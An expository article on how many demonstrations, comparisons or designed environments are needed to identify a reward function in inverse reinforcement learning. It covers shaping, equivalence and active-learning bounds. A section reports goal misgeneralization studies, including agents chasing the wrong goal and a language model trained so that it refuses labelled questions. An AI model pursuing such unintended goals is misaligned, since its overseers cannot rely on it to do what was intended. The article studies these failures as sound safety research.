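# How many demonstrations, comparisons or designed environments it takes to identify a reward function

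## Rewards, environments and the cost of asking

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an algorithm, called the learner, receives a record of the actions of a competent person or agent, called the expert, and searches for the reward function that would make those actions sensible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an economist watching workers choose between job offers, a researcher studying physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer watching expert pilots fly a helicopter. In each case the data contain situations and choices but no rewards. Econometricians have worked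 on nearly the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice.

Copying an expert works as long as the circumstances stay the same. A learner that knows the expert's reward can also work out what the expert would do somewhere new, which is why *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats the reward as the goal in itself. But a given piece of behaviour usually fits many rewards, so the learner has to ask the expert for more information, and experts' time is expensive.

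In the usual mathematical setting, an environment consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the dynamics (the rules, possibly random, that determine which state follows each action), and a starting state. The reward is specified separately. A policy is a choice of action for every state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and the standard assumption is that the expert follows a policy with the highest value.

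### A corridor with a coin

In a simple example, an expert stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left, with a coin on cell 5. At each step the expert can move left, move right or stay. A state is the expert's cell together with the coin's cell, which gives 25 states. The expert cannot move the coin, so only five of these states can occur while the coin lies on cell 5. The expert starts on cell 1, walks right four times and then stays on cell 5.

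The expert may get a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the coin's cell, or it may get 1 for every step at the right end, whether or not the coin is there. With γ = 0.9, the walk is worth 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 6.56, under either reward, and no other walk is worth more. Even a thousand such runs, from any starting cell, would not help the learner tell the two rewards apart.

There are infinitely many other candidates. Let *a* be the reward for the coin's cell and *b* the reward for the right end. With the coin on cell 5, the two rewards always arrive together, so the expert's behaviour depends only on whether *a* + *b* is positive. An expert who mildly dislikes the right end (*b* = −1) but loves coins (*a* = 3) walks the same way. So might an expert whose rewards are all zero, since every policy is then equally good. The rewards that the learner considers form its hypothesis class,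 and those that fit every answer so far form the consistent set, which in this corridor stays infinite however many answers the learner gets.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes what the expert does. But confusing the coin with the right end matters when the coin is somewhere else. If the coin is in cell 1 and the start is cell 3, an expert who wants the coin goes left, while one who wants the right end goes right. If the true reward is for the coin but the learner has guessed the right end, it goes to cell 5 and collects nothing, when it could have collected 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. That loss, measured by the true reward, is the suboptimality of the learner's guess.

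### Goal misgeneralization

The corridor is a simplified version of a real experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. In training it was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or dies has a capability failure instead, which is perhaps less worrying.

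The designers of this experiment rewarded exactly what they wanted, but in levels where two goals earned the same score. This differs from goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as giving a system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such a situation goal-environment ambiguity, in which nobody could tell two goals apart by behaviour in training, but could outside it. Langosco and colleagues themselves compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer cannot tell which reward lies behind the behaviour. In their experiment the training signal cannot separate the goals, so the agent learns whichever is easier to learn with that network and training algorithm.

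When several rewards fit an agent's training equally well, it is hard to predict which one the agent will pursue. The most systematic recent evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, who trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one such goal and others had two in succession. Each agent was then tested in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, to see which it reached first. An agent trained on a red cross might meet a blue cross and a red ring, and nothing in its training settles the choice. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mostly went to red objects. In a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained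 to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. These are small networks in toy mazes, and their particular preferences probably mean little for other systems. But the preferences were orderly, and that does seem to matter. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. It therefore makes sense to ask which reward such an agent pursues, even when nobody chose it.

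Language models can be made to fail in the same way. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small model to mix two characters, one that answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and one that does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Because the researchers deliberately built in the ambiguity, the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

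Varying the training environments helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in it. But Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze. It kept relying on the corner after they began scattering the cheese nearby, and this habit faded only when they scattered the cheese quite widely. So a set of environments may be varied enough to distinguish two goals in principle without making a trained network adopt the right one. The theorems of inverse reinforcement learning assume an idealised learner that draws every available conclusion from every answer.

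### Three ways of asking

A learner can get the answer it needs by changing the environment and watching what the expert does. Moving the coin is one example, and Amin and Singh give a richer one. An expert in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y on the way has a smaller reward. Adding walls shows which is true, and further walls show how the two rewards compare. If the expert turns aside to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, this puts rough limits on their relative worth. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), an expert faces mazes with three goal squares and always walks to the nearest, so a fixed maze could never reveal the other two. The algorithm located all three after three mazes, each chosen in light of the expert's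 previous behaviour.

The form of the demonstrations in each environment also matters. A demonstration can be a full policy, which gives an action for every state, or a single trajectory, which records the states and actions of one run. Full policies make proofs easier but can assume too much. In the corridor, a policy for all 25 states would include what the expert does when the coin lies on cell 1, which is the very thing in doubt. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a full policy is unrealistic when some states are unreachable, and require only that the learner know how often the expert visits each state.

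A second possibility is to leave the environment unchanged and ask the expert what it would do in a given state. This is useful if the expert seldom visits that state and the learner doesn't know how it acts there. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the corridor, because with the coin on cell 5 the expert would answer "go right" from cells 1 to 4 and "stay" from cell 5, whichever reward is true. Asking about a state in which the coin lies on cell 1 would resolve the ambiguity, but that is equivalent to moving the coin.

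Finally, the learner can describe two outcomes and ask which is better. For example, it can ask whether the expert would rather stand on cell 2 with the coin there or on cell 5 with the coin still on cell 2. Nobody has to build anything, and one reply separates the two explanations. But each reply is only a yes or no, so it carries very little information, and people answer inconsistently when the options are close. A common model of this inconsistency sets the probability of preferring A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), a logistic function of the difference in scores. Brown and Young fit the same rule to their agents' choices. Under this rule, people are equally likely to choose either option when the scores are equal, and they choose the better option 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1.

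### Enough and unavoidable

If the expert is reliable, one well-chosen question is enough to tell whether the reward is for the coin or for the right end. The number of questions a learner must ask is its query complexity. If the expert is unreliable, sample complexity also matters. This is the number of random observations the learner needs to get within an error ε of the truth, with a probability of failure of at most δ.

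Suppose two outcomes differ in score by 0.4, so that the expert names the better one about 60% of the time. The learner repeats the question and takes the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its mean, guarantees that about 150 replies are enough for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If the scores differ by only 0.2, the expert is right about 55% of the time and the guarantee requires about 600 replies, four times as many.

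A figure like 150 is an upper bound, meaning that a known method provably succeeds with that many observations. A better method or a better proof might lower the figure. Here the proof is loose, since a direct calculation for the same majority vote gives about 70. A lower bound is a number of observations below which no method, known or unknown, can succeed in every case. Upper bounds are usually easier to prove. Because either bound can be loose, a large upper bound alone is poor evidence that a problem is hard, and a small lower bound alone doesn't show that it is easy. When the two bounds grow at the same rate, the number of observations needed is known up to a constant factor.

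The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors. A count is O(*d*) if it is at most some fixed multiple of *d* once *d* is large. That multiple might be 2 or 2,000, so the notation helps in judging how the count grows with the problem, but not in planning a particular experiment. Three rates of growth are common: log *n* is typical when there are *n* candidate rewards and each reply eliminates half of the remaining candidates, *d* when the learner must determine *d* separate numbers one at a time, and 1/ε² when it averages away noise. The table sets all constants to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms, rounded up.

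| Size *x* | log *n*, for *n* = *x* candidates | *d*, for *d* = *x* numbers | 1/ε², for an error of ε = 1/*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 7 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Amin and colleagues give a bound of O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations for a learner that may choose any task, and a bound of O(*d*² log(*d*/ε)) mistakes for a learner that must take tasks as they come. Increasing *d* from 10 to 20 at ε = 0.1 multiplies the second expression by about 4.6 and leaves the first unchanged.

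Comparing these bounds directly can be misleading because they do not all count the same thing. A full policy contains an action for every state, so Amin and Singh can build environments in which the expert chooses between many pairs of states in a single demonstration. Their method finds the best of 1,000 states in 10 demonstrations by halving the number of candidates each time. A learner that can only ask about one pair at a time needs 999 comparisons.

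## When two reward functions count as the same

Query complexity depends on how much of the reward the learner has to identify. No number of queries is enough to recover the expert's exact reward values, because different values can produce the same behaviour in every possible environment. One demonstration is enough if the learner only has to match the expert in the corridor, with the coin where it is. Most theorems cover something in between, so two bounds on the number of queries needed to "identify the reward" can easily be bounds on different problems.

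### The rewards that fit an observation

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose that an environment has *d* states and that R is the list of their rewards. In the notation of Amin and Singh, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is a table with one row per state, giving the probability of each next state after action *a*. P_π is the same table for the actions that π chooses, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list V of state values under π. It solves V = R + γP_πV, in which a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Multiplying V by P_π − P_a gives, for each state, the average value of the next state under π minus the average under *a*. The policy is optimal if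 none of these differences is negative for any action *a*, meaning the expert could never gain by switching to another action for one step.

In the corridor with the coin on cell 5, the values of cells 1 to 5 are *a* + *b* multiplied by 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, where *a* is again the reward for the coin's cell and *b* is the reward for the right end. The values rise towards the right whenever *a* + *b* is positive, so all the inequalities reduce to *a* + *b* ≥ 0. The consistent set is half of the plane of pairs (*a*, *b*).

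Each further experiment adds inequalities and can shrink the consistent set. Suppose the coin moves to cell 1 and the expert walks left from every cell. Then *a* can't be negative, and because the expert leaves cell 5, *b* is at most 0.729*a*. Together with the earlier result, this leaves the wedge −*a* ≤ *b* ≤ 0.729*a*. The learner now knows that the expert likes the coin (unless both rewards are zero), but the expert might dislike the right end, ignore it or like it half as much as the coin. From a single run starting at cell 3, the learner would have learned only that *b* is at most *a*, because that run doesn't show what the expert does on cell 5.

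*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) calls the consistent set the feasible set, which is now the common term. Its definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal only from the starting state, a weaker condition than Amin and Singh's. Under either definition, estimating the whole set takes a very large number of samples when there are many states.

### Differences that no experiment can reveal

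Amin and Singh divide the remaining ambiguity into two parts. Two rewards are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. The first part, representational unidentifiability, occurs when the consistent set contains several equivalent rewards, which the learner cannot tell apart and does not need to. If the set contains rewards that are not equivalent, as with the coin and the right end, the experiments so far were not informative enough, and the problem is called experimental unidentifiability. More experiments can reduce this second kind of ambiguity.

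Amin and Singh give the example of an environment with four states whose rewards are (1, 2, 3, 4). Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The two lists count as the same reward function because subtracting a constant changes the value of every policy by the same amount (with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 lowers each value by 10), and dividing by a positive number only changes the units. Amin and Singh prove that these are the only differences that two equivalent reward functions can have when the reward depends only on the state and the learner may try any environment. They therefore represent each class of equivalent rewards by a canonical form, shifted and rescaled so that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1.

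The rewards (1, 2, 3, 5) differ from (1, 2, 3, 4) only in state 4, but they have a different canonical form, (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1), so some environment must separate the two. In one such environment, the expert can either stay in state 3 permanently or take a gamble that leads permanently to state 4 with probability 0.6 and to state 1 with probability 0.4. The gamble is worth an average of 2.8 per step under (1, 2, 3, 4), so the expert stays, but 3.4 under (1, 2, 3, 5), so the expert gambles.

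A constant reward is the only kind that the learner can never rule out. The all-zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities in any environment, so in the corridor the point *a* = *b* = 0 remains in the wedge however often the coin moves. The learner also can't be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent expert. Such an expert might act exactly like one who wants coins, and an algorithm that answered "indifferent" would then be wrong about the one who does. Amin and Singh therefore require the right answer, up to equivalence, only when the true reward is not constant. This exemption seems reasonable, since few people study an expert they believe is indifferent.

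### Why a known reward fixes the unit

Amin and colleagues (2017) treat two reward functions as the same if they differ by a constant, but not if they differ by rescaling. Their expert maximises the sum of a private reward θ, which stays the same across tasks, and each task's own reward, which the learner knows. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parking successfully, and θ might include courtesy to other drivers.

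The known task reward sets a scale for measuring the unknown one. Suppose the coin is on cell 1, the expert starts on cell 3, and the task gives a reward of 1.5 for each step on cell 5. An expert who values the coin at 1 goes right, and one who values it at 2 goes left. Without the task reward, both would go left. So (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) count as the same reward in the 2016 setting but as different rewards in the 2017 one.

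To prove that only a constant remains undetermined, take two candidates, θ and θ′, whose difference varies across states, and set the task reward to −θ′. An expert with reward θ′ now gets zero in every state and is indifferent. An expert with reward θ gets θ − θ′, which varies, so in some environment this expert is not indifferent. Amin and colleagues get a canonical form by fixing the reward of one reference state at 0, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1, 2, 3).

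The task reward also removes the difficulty with indifferent experts, because the learner can see that an expert whose private reward is zero follows the task reward. These benefits all depend on the expert adding the task reward to their own at face value. A person who treats a promised bonus of 1.5 as if it were 1 would mislead the learner about the size of the person's own reward.

### Potential shaping

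So far the reward has depended only on the state. If it may also depend on the action and on the next state, there are many more harmless changes. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s. This is potential shaping. Over a whole run, the bonus for each step cancels against part of the bonus for the next, and the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount.

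In the corridor, let the potential of a cell be its number, and let γ = 0.9. Each step right earns a positive bonus, from 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 for moving from cell 1 to cell 2 down to 0.5 for moving from cell 4 to cell 5, but staying on cell 5 earns −0.5 per step. Starting from cell 1, the discounted total bonus is −1 whether the expert walks to cell 5 and stays there, stands still on cell 1, or paces up and down.

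*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the resulting redundancy using an example with two states and two actions that both lead from the first state to the second. If each action's reward can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the candidate reward functions fill a square. Only the difference between the two rewards affects behaviour, so the square reduces to a line segment from −1 to 1, where each point is a class of equivalent reward functions. Setting the second action's reward to 0 and centring the two rewards around 0 are equally correct ways to represent each class.

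Shaping matters because of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates with its qualifications. Shaping always preserves the optimal policies of a discounted problem. Apart from changes of scale and constant, it is the only kind of added transition reward that does so without assumptions about the dynamics or the original reward. In a particular environment, many other changes may also preserve the optimal policies.

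If the shaping term depends on the next state, shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal under any dynamics, as long as γ stays the same. But if the learner stores its reward as a table with one entry for each state and action, each entry includes the average potential of the next state under the dynamics of the demonstrations. If the dynamics change, the entries still use the old averages, so the shaping bonuses no longer cancel.

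Suppose the expert wants only the coin, on cell 5, at 1 per step, and the learner's table contains this reward plus the bonus above. Under the original controls, the table leads to the right behaviour. Now suppose the "right" button moves the player left and the "left" button moves it right. The expert adapts and walks to the coin. In the learner's table, pressing "right" on cell 1 still earns 0.8, although it now only pushes the player against the wall. Doing this forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 in the table, while staying on the coin is worth 5, so the learner walks to cell 1 from wherever it starts and stays there. Demonstrations under several different dynamics reduce this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, analyses this for experts who act with some randomness.

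In the standard model, an entropy-regularised expert chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's long-run value, so good actions are likely but not certain. Kang sets out the theorem, due to Magnac and Thesmar and later to Cao and colleagues, that two rewards on states and actions produce the same choice probabilities under fixed dynamics if and only if they differ by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind to continuous state spaces.

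There are several ways to remove the shaping by assumption:

- The learner can require the reward to depend on the state alone. In the corridor with the coin on cell 5, a non-constant potential always gives different bonuses to different actions, so this requirement excludes it. It fails where all actions lead to the same place, because state rewards then can't influence any choice.
- Econometricians usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. Kang points out that this fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent.
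- One can use the optimal value of each state as its potential. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the rewards are then never positive, a form it calls normal. The best actions get 0, and the others get minus the amount they lose. In the coin example, staying on cell 4 for a step gets −0.9 and stepping back to cell 3 gets −1.71.

The normal form makes the best policy obvious, but it would transfer poorly to a new environment because all its values depend on the old dynamics.

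### What each kind of data leaves open

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. With the coin on cell 5, a perfect expert shows only that *a* + *b* is not negative. An entropy-regularised expert also shows how large the sum is, because it makes fewer wrong turns when the reward is bigger, but no amount of such data can determine *a* and *b* separately.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain ambiguous if the learner had unlimited data of each kind from a fixed environment. The table lists some of the results. A run is unreachable if it cannot occur from any permitted start, and a transition is impossible if the dynamics give it probability zero.

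| Unlimited data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| The full policy of an expert with a known level of randomness | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states |
| Logistic comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
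| Logistic comparisons of fragments of runs | Only rewards on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least the scale, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over complete runs | Exactly the scale, that shaping, and rewards on unreachable transitions |

Logistic comparisons, in which the expert makes more mistakes when the options' scores are closer, leave less ambiguity than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes reveals the difference in scores. Suppose each run is a single step in one state and the expert compares state 4 with state 3. Under the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), the scores differ by 1 and the expert chooses state 4 about 73% of the time. Under (1, 2, 3, 5), they differ by 2 and the expert chooses state 4 about 88% of the time. An error-free expert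 always chooses state 4 in both cases, so its choices don't distinguish the two reward functions.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. It also requires a known noise level, which fixes the unit, as the known task reward does. Without it, the learner can't tell a careful expert with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

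Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues call a data source sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards it can't distinguish lead to the same result for that purpose. Most sources are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons of runs may not be, because they reveal only the order of the runs, which isn't enough to evaluate gambles.

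Their result for a new environment is much more pessimistic. Suppose the reward may depend on the next state, and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 0 and 2, so behaviour can't distinguish them. But if the dynamics change so that the second outcome is certain, the action is worth 1 under the first reward function and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose dynamics change, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action any chosen value in the new environment. The proof applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on the state and action can't be divided differently among the outcomes, although shaping can still cause failures like the one with the swapped buttons.

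### How close is close enough

Finitely many noisy answers never determine a reward exactly, so the theorems also need a measure of error. Amin and Singh use the largest error in any state, after putting both rewards in canonical form. An ε of 0.1 means that no state's reward is off by more than a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Amin and colleagues also use the suboptimality of the guess.

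If the guessed reward is close to the true reward in every state, the policy that is best for the guess has low suboptimality. Let θ be the true reward and θ̂ the guess, and let η and η̂ be the shares of discounted time that the best policy for each spends in each state. Following the guess's best policy loses θ·(η − η̂). Because η̂ is best for the guess, θ̂·(η − η̂) is at most zero, so the loss is at most (θ − θ̂)·(η − η̂). If no state's reward is off by more than ε, this is at most 2ε, because the shares in η and in η̂ each add up to 1. This bound applies to values multiplied by 1 − γ, as in Amin and colleagues' definition. In the corridor's ordinary units it is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε. When the coin is on cell 1 and the start is on cell 3, the available value is 8.1, so ε must be about 0.04 or less for the bound to guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of that.

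Low loss in a single environment doesn't guarantee an accurate guess if that environment doesn't separate the candidates. With the coin on cell 5, a learner that guesses "right end" when the truth is "coin" loses nothing. But its largest error is 1, the maximum for rewards between 0 and 1, because it is completely wrong about cell 5 when the coin lies elsewhere. Amin and colleagues prove, in a slightly more general setting, that if no possible task could make the learner lose more than ε, then no component of its guess is off by more than ε. As in their proof about constants, they choose a task reward that cancels the guess, which leaves the learner indifferent while the expert still has a preference.

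*STARC* (2023) proposes a family of distances that track suboptimality more closely. One of them, described in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), puts both rewards into a canonical form that removes shaping, divides each by its length, and halves the distance between the results to give a number between 0 and 1. Two rewards rank policies in almost the same order when this number is near 0, and in almost the opposite order when it is near 1. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5, which means they are nearly unrelated. The distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the upper bound for every distance in the family. These guarantees are strong, but they hold only for the dynamics used in the calculation. On the five states with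 the coin on cell 5, the coin reward and the right-end reward are identical, so their distance is 0.

All these measures compare the learner's guess with the true reward, which the learner can't see. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under a candidate reward. If the gap is zero, the reward is in the feasible set, and if it is small, the reward is nearly compatible with the expert's behaviour. This gap is easier to estimate, but it depends on the scale of the reward. For example, a reward of 0.001 per step for standing on cell 1 is a very poor explanation of an expert who walks away from that cell, yet the gap is only 0.009.

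Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight each error by how much the demonstrations could have revealed about it. For a reward with parameters θ, their measure is (θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂), where the matrix A describes how sharply the fit to the expert's behaviour worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. With the coin on cell 5, only the sum *a* + *b* affects the fit. The direction in which *a* and *b* increase equally is the identifiable subspace, the part of the parameter space that these demonstrations can reveal. Raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by 1 leaves the fit unchanged, so the measure gives this error no weight, even though it changes the relative reward of the coin and the right end. Adding demonstrations with the coin on another cell gives this error a positive weight.

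## How many answers it takes to tell hypotheses apart

Even after we count equivalent rewards as one, many candidate rewards, or hypotheses, usually remain. The number of questions the learner needs to find the right one depends on how many hypotheses there are, how much an answer can reveal, and which questions the learner can ask. Much of the theory comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the data points that a person will label. The labels correspond to an expert's answers, and the candidate labelling rules correspond to candidate rewards.

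### Counting the possible answers

Suppose each answer takes one of *k* values. After *q* questions there are at most *k*^*q* different sequences of answers. If there are more hypotheses than sequences, at least two hypotheses produce the same sequence. The learner knows only the answers, so it makes the same guess in both cases and is wrong in one of them. To avoid this it needs *k*^*q* ≥ |H|, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, which means

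*q* ≥ log |H| / log *k*.

With 2²⁰ rewards (about a million) and yes/no answers, the learner needs at least 20 questions. If each answer is one of three actions (left, right or stay), the minimum is 13. A full policy for the 25 states of the corridor can take 3²⁵ values, about 850 billion, so the minimum drops to one demonstration. This is consistent with Amin and Singh's result that a few well-chosen environments are enough. But a full policy provides that much information only if the candidate rewards lead to different actions in many states, and in most environments they don't.

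If all 2²⁰ rewards are equally likely, a learner needs at least 20 yes/no questions on average to identify the right one. It can identify some rewards in fewer questions, but only by using more than 20 on others.

### When some answers are wrong

Now suppose that each yes/no answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. An error-free answer carries at most one bit, which is the information in a yes or no when both are equally likely. A noisy answer carries at most

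C = 1 − h(0.1), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

C is the capacity of the noisy channel between the expert and the learner, and h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. When p is 0.1, h(p) is about 0.47 and C is about 0.53, so identifying one of 2²⁰ rewards takes about 20/0.53, or 38, answers.

The learner can never be quite certain when answers are noisy, so an exact bound has to allow for failure. Fano's inequality provides one. Suppose that N rewards are equally likely beforehand and that the learner's final guess is wrong with probability at most δ. Then the answers leave at most h(δ) + δ log₂(N − 1) bits of uncertainty. The h(δ) covers whether the guess is right, and the rest covers which of the other N − 1 rewards is true if it isn't. The learner began with log₂ N bits of uncertainty and each answer removes at most C on average, so

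*q* ≥ [log₂ N − h(δ) − δ log₂(N − 1)] / C.

A learner that accepts a 5% chance of failure needs at least 36 answers. The requirement approaches 38 as δ approaches zero.

The number of answers needed rises steeply as answers get closer to coin flips. For the same 2²⁰ rewards, it goes from 38 to about 690 if answers are wrong 40% of the time, and to about 2,770 if they are wrong 45% of the time. Here too, halving the expert's advantage over chance quadruples the number of answers needed.

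These are lower bounds, and a simple method needs many more answers. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, the learner can reach 95% confidence by asking each of 20 questions nine times and taking the majority answer, for a total of 180 answers. A general formula in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives 760 because its proof uses a loose inequality.

Nowak's better method gives every hypothesis a weight. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weights of the hypotheses that agree with it by, say, 0.8 and the others by 0.2, then rescales. A wrong answer lowers the true reward's weight but doesn't rule it out, so later answers can raise the weight again. If the questions split the hypotheses well, this method needs a constant times log N answers, as in the case without noise. Both methods assume that repeated questions get independent answers, but an expert who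 misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again, so repeating it doesn't correct the error.

### Rewards that vary continuously

A reward usually consists of real numbers, so there are infinitely many hypotheses. The counting argument still works if the learner only has to get within ε of each number. Suppose there are *d* unknown rewards, each between 0 and 1. If two candidates differ by more than 2ε in some state, no single guess is within ε of both, so the learner must be able to tell them apart. Spacing values just over 2ε apart gives about 1/(2ε) values per state, and so a grid of about (1/(2ε))^*d* candidates. With yes/no answers the learner needs at least

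*d* log₂(1/(2ε))

questions, which grows like *d* log(1/ε).

In an environment with 12 states, where the learner knows which state is best (reward 1) and which is worst (reward 0), ten rewards are unknown. For ε = 0.1, the grid has 5¹⁰ candidates and the learner needs at least 24 questions. For ε = 0.01 it needs at least 57, and for ε = 0.001 at least 90. Each extra decimal place of precision adds about 33 questions to this minimum, and doubling the number of unknown rewards doubles it.

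A learner can nearly reach these lower bounds if it may ask about gambles. It can ask whether the expert prefers a given state to a gamble that yields the best state with probability 0.5 and the worst state otherwise. The answer shows whether that state's reward is above or below 0.5, and each further question, with the probability adjusted, halves the range in which the reward could lie. This method takes 30, 60 and 90 questions for the three levels of accuracy.

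### Goals that the learner can test only one at a time

Both of these examples reach the logarithmic bound because the learner can ask questions that split the candidates roughly in half. Suppose instead that an expert wants exactly one of 1,024 objects, and that each test environment has room for only one object. The expert walks to the object if it is the right one and otherwise stays put. Staying put eliminates only one candidate, so the learner needs 1,023 tests in the worst case, since it can infer the last object without testing it. The counting bound of 10 tests still holds but is almost useless here, because the expert will almost certainly stay put in the first test, which therefore provides only about 0.011 bits on average.

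If the learner can test only one goal at a time, it needs N − 1 questions to identify one of N goals, or 1,023 questions for 1,024 goals. If an environment has room for all 1,024 objects, the learner can put half on the left and half on the right, see which way the expert goes, and repeat with the half the expert chose. This finds the goal in 10 questions. The difference comes entirely from the environments available.

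The same difficulty can arise in much less contrived classes. Suppose the expert accepts an object if a weighted sum of its two features is above some cutoff. If the objects are plotted by their features, the accepted ones lie on one side of a straight line. In Dasgupta (2004), *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, the objects lie on a circle, so a line can separate any single object from all the others. An expert who accepts nothing and one who accepts only object 17 then give different answers only about object 17. To be sure that the expert accepts nothing, the learner must ask about every object, even though the class has only two weights and a cutoff.

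Richer questions also reduce the number of answers needed. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) let the learner ask whether every object in a region would get a given answer, such as "yes". In the plane, two lines can always divide the objects into four regions with at least about a quarter of them in each. The boundary between accepted and rejected objects is a straight line, so it misses at least one region. Asking whether each region is all "yes" or all "no" therefore takes at most eight questions and classifies at least about a quarter of the objects. Repeating the process on the rest classifies 1,000 objects in fewer than 200 questions.

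However, each question is harder to pose. Kontonis and colleagues prove that for some classes the regions must be about as complex as the hypotheses, or the number of questions again grows as a power of the number of objects. An environment with 512 objects on each side may also be impractical to build.

### Teaching dimension, star number and eluder dimension

Theorists have defined several quantities that distinguish classes where the logarithm is attainable from those where it isn't. Two classes of 1,024 hypotheses each illustrate the difference. In the first, the expert wants one of 1,024 objects, and the learner can test them one at a time. In the second, the expert does a chore if the payment is at least *t* coins, where *t* is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and the learner can offer any payment from 1 to 1,023 coins. The learner can find *t* in 10 questions by halving the range of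 possible values each time.

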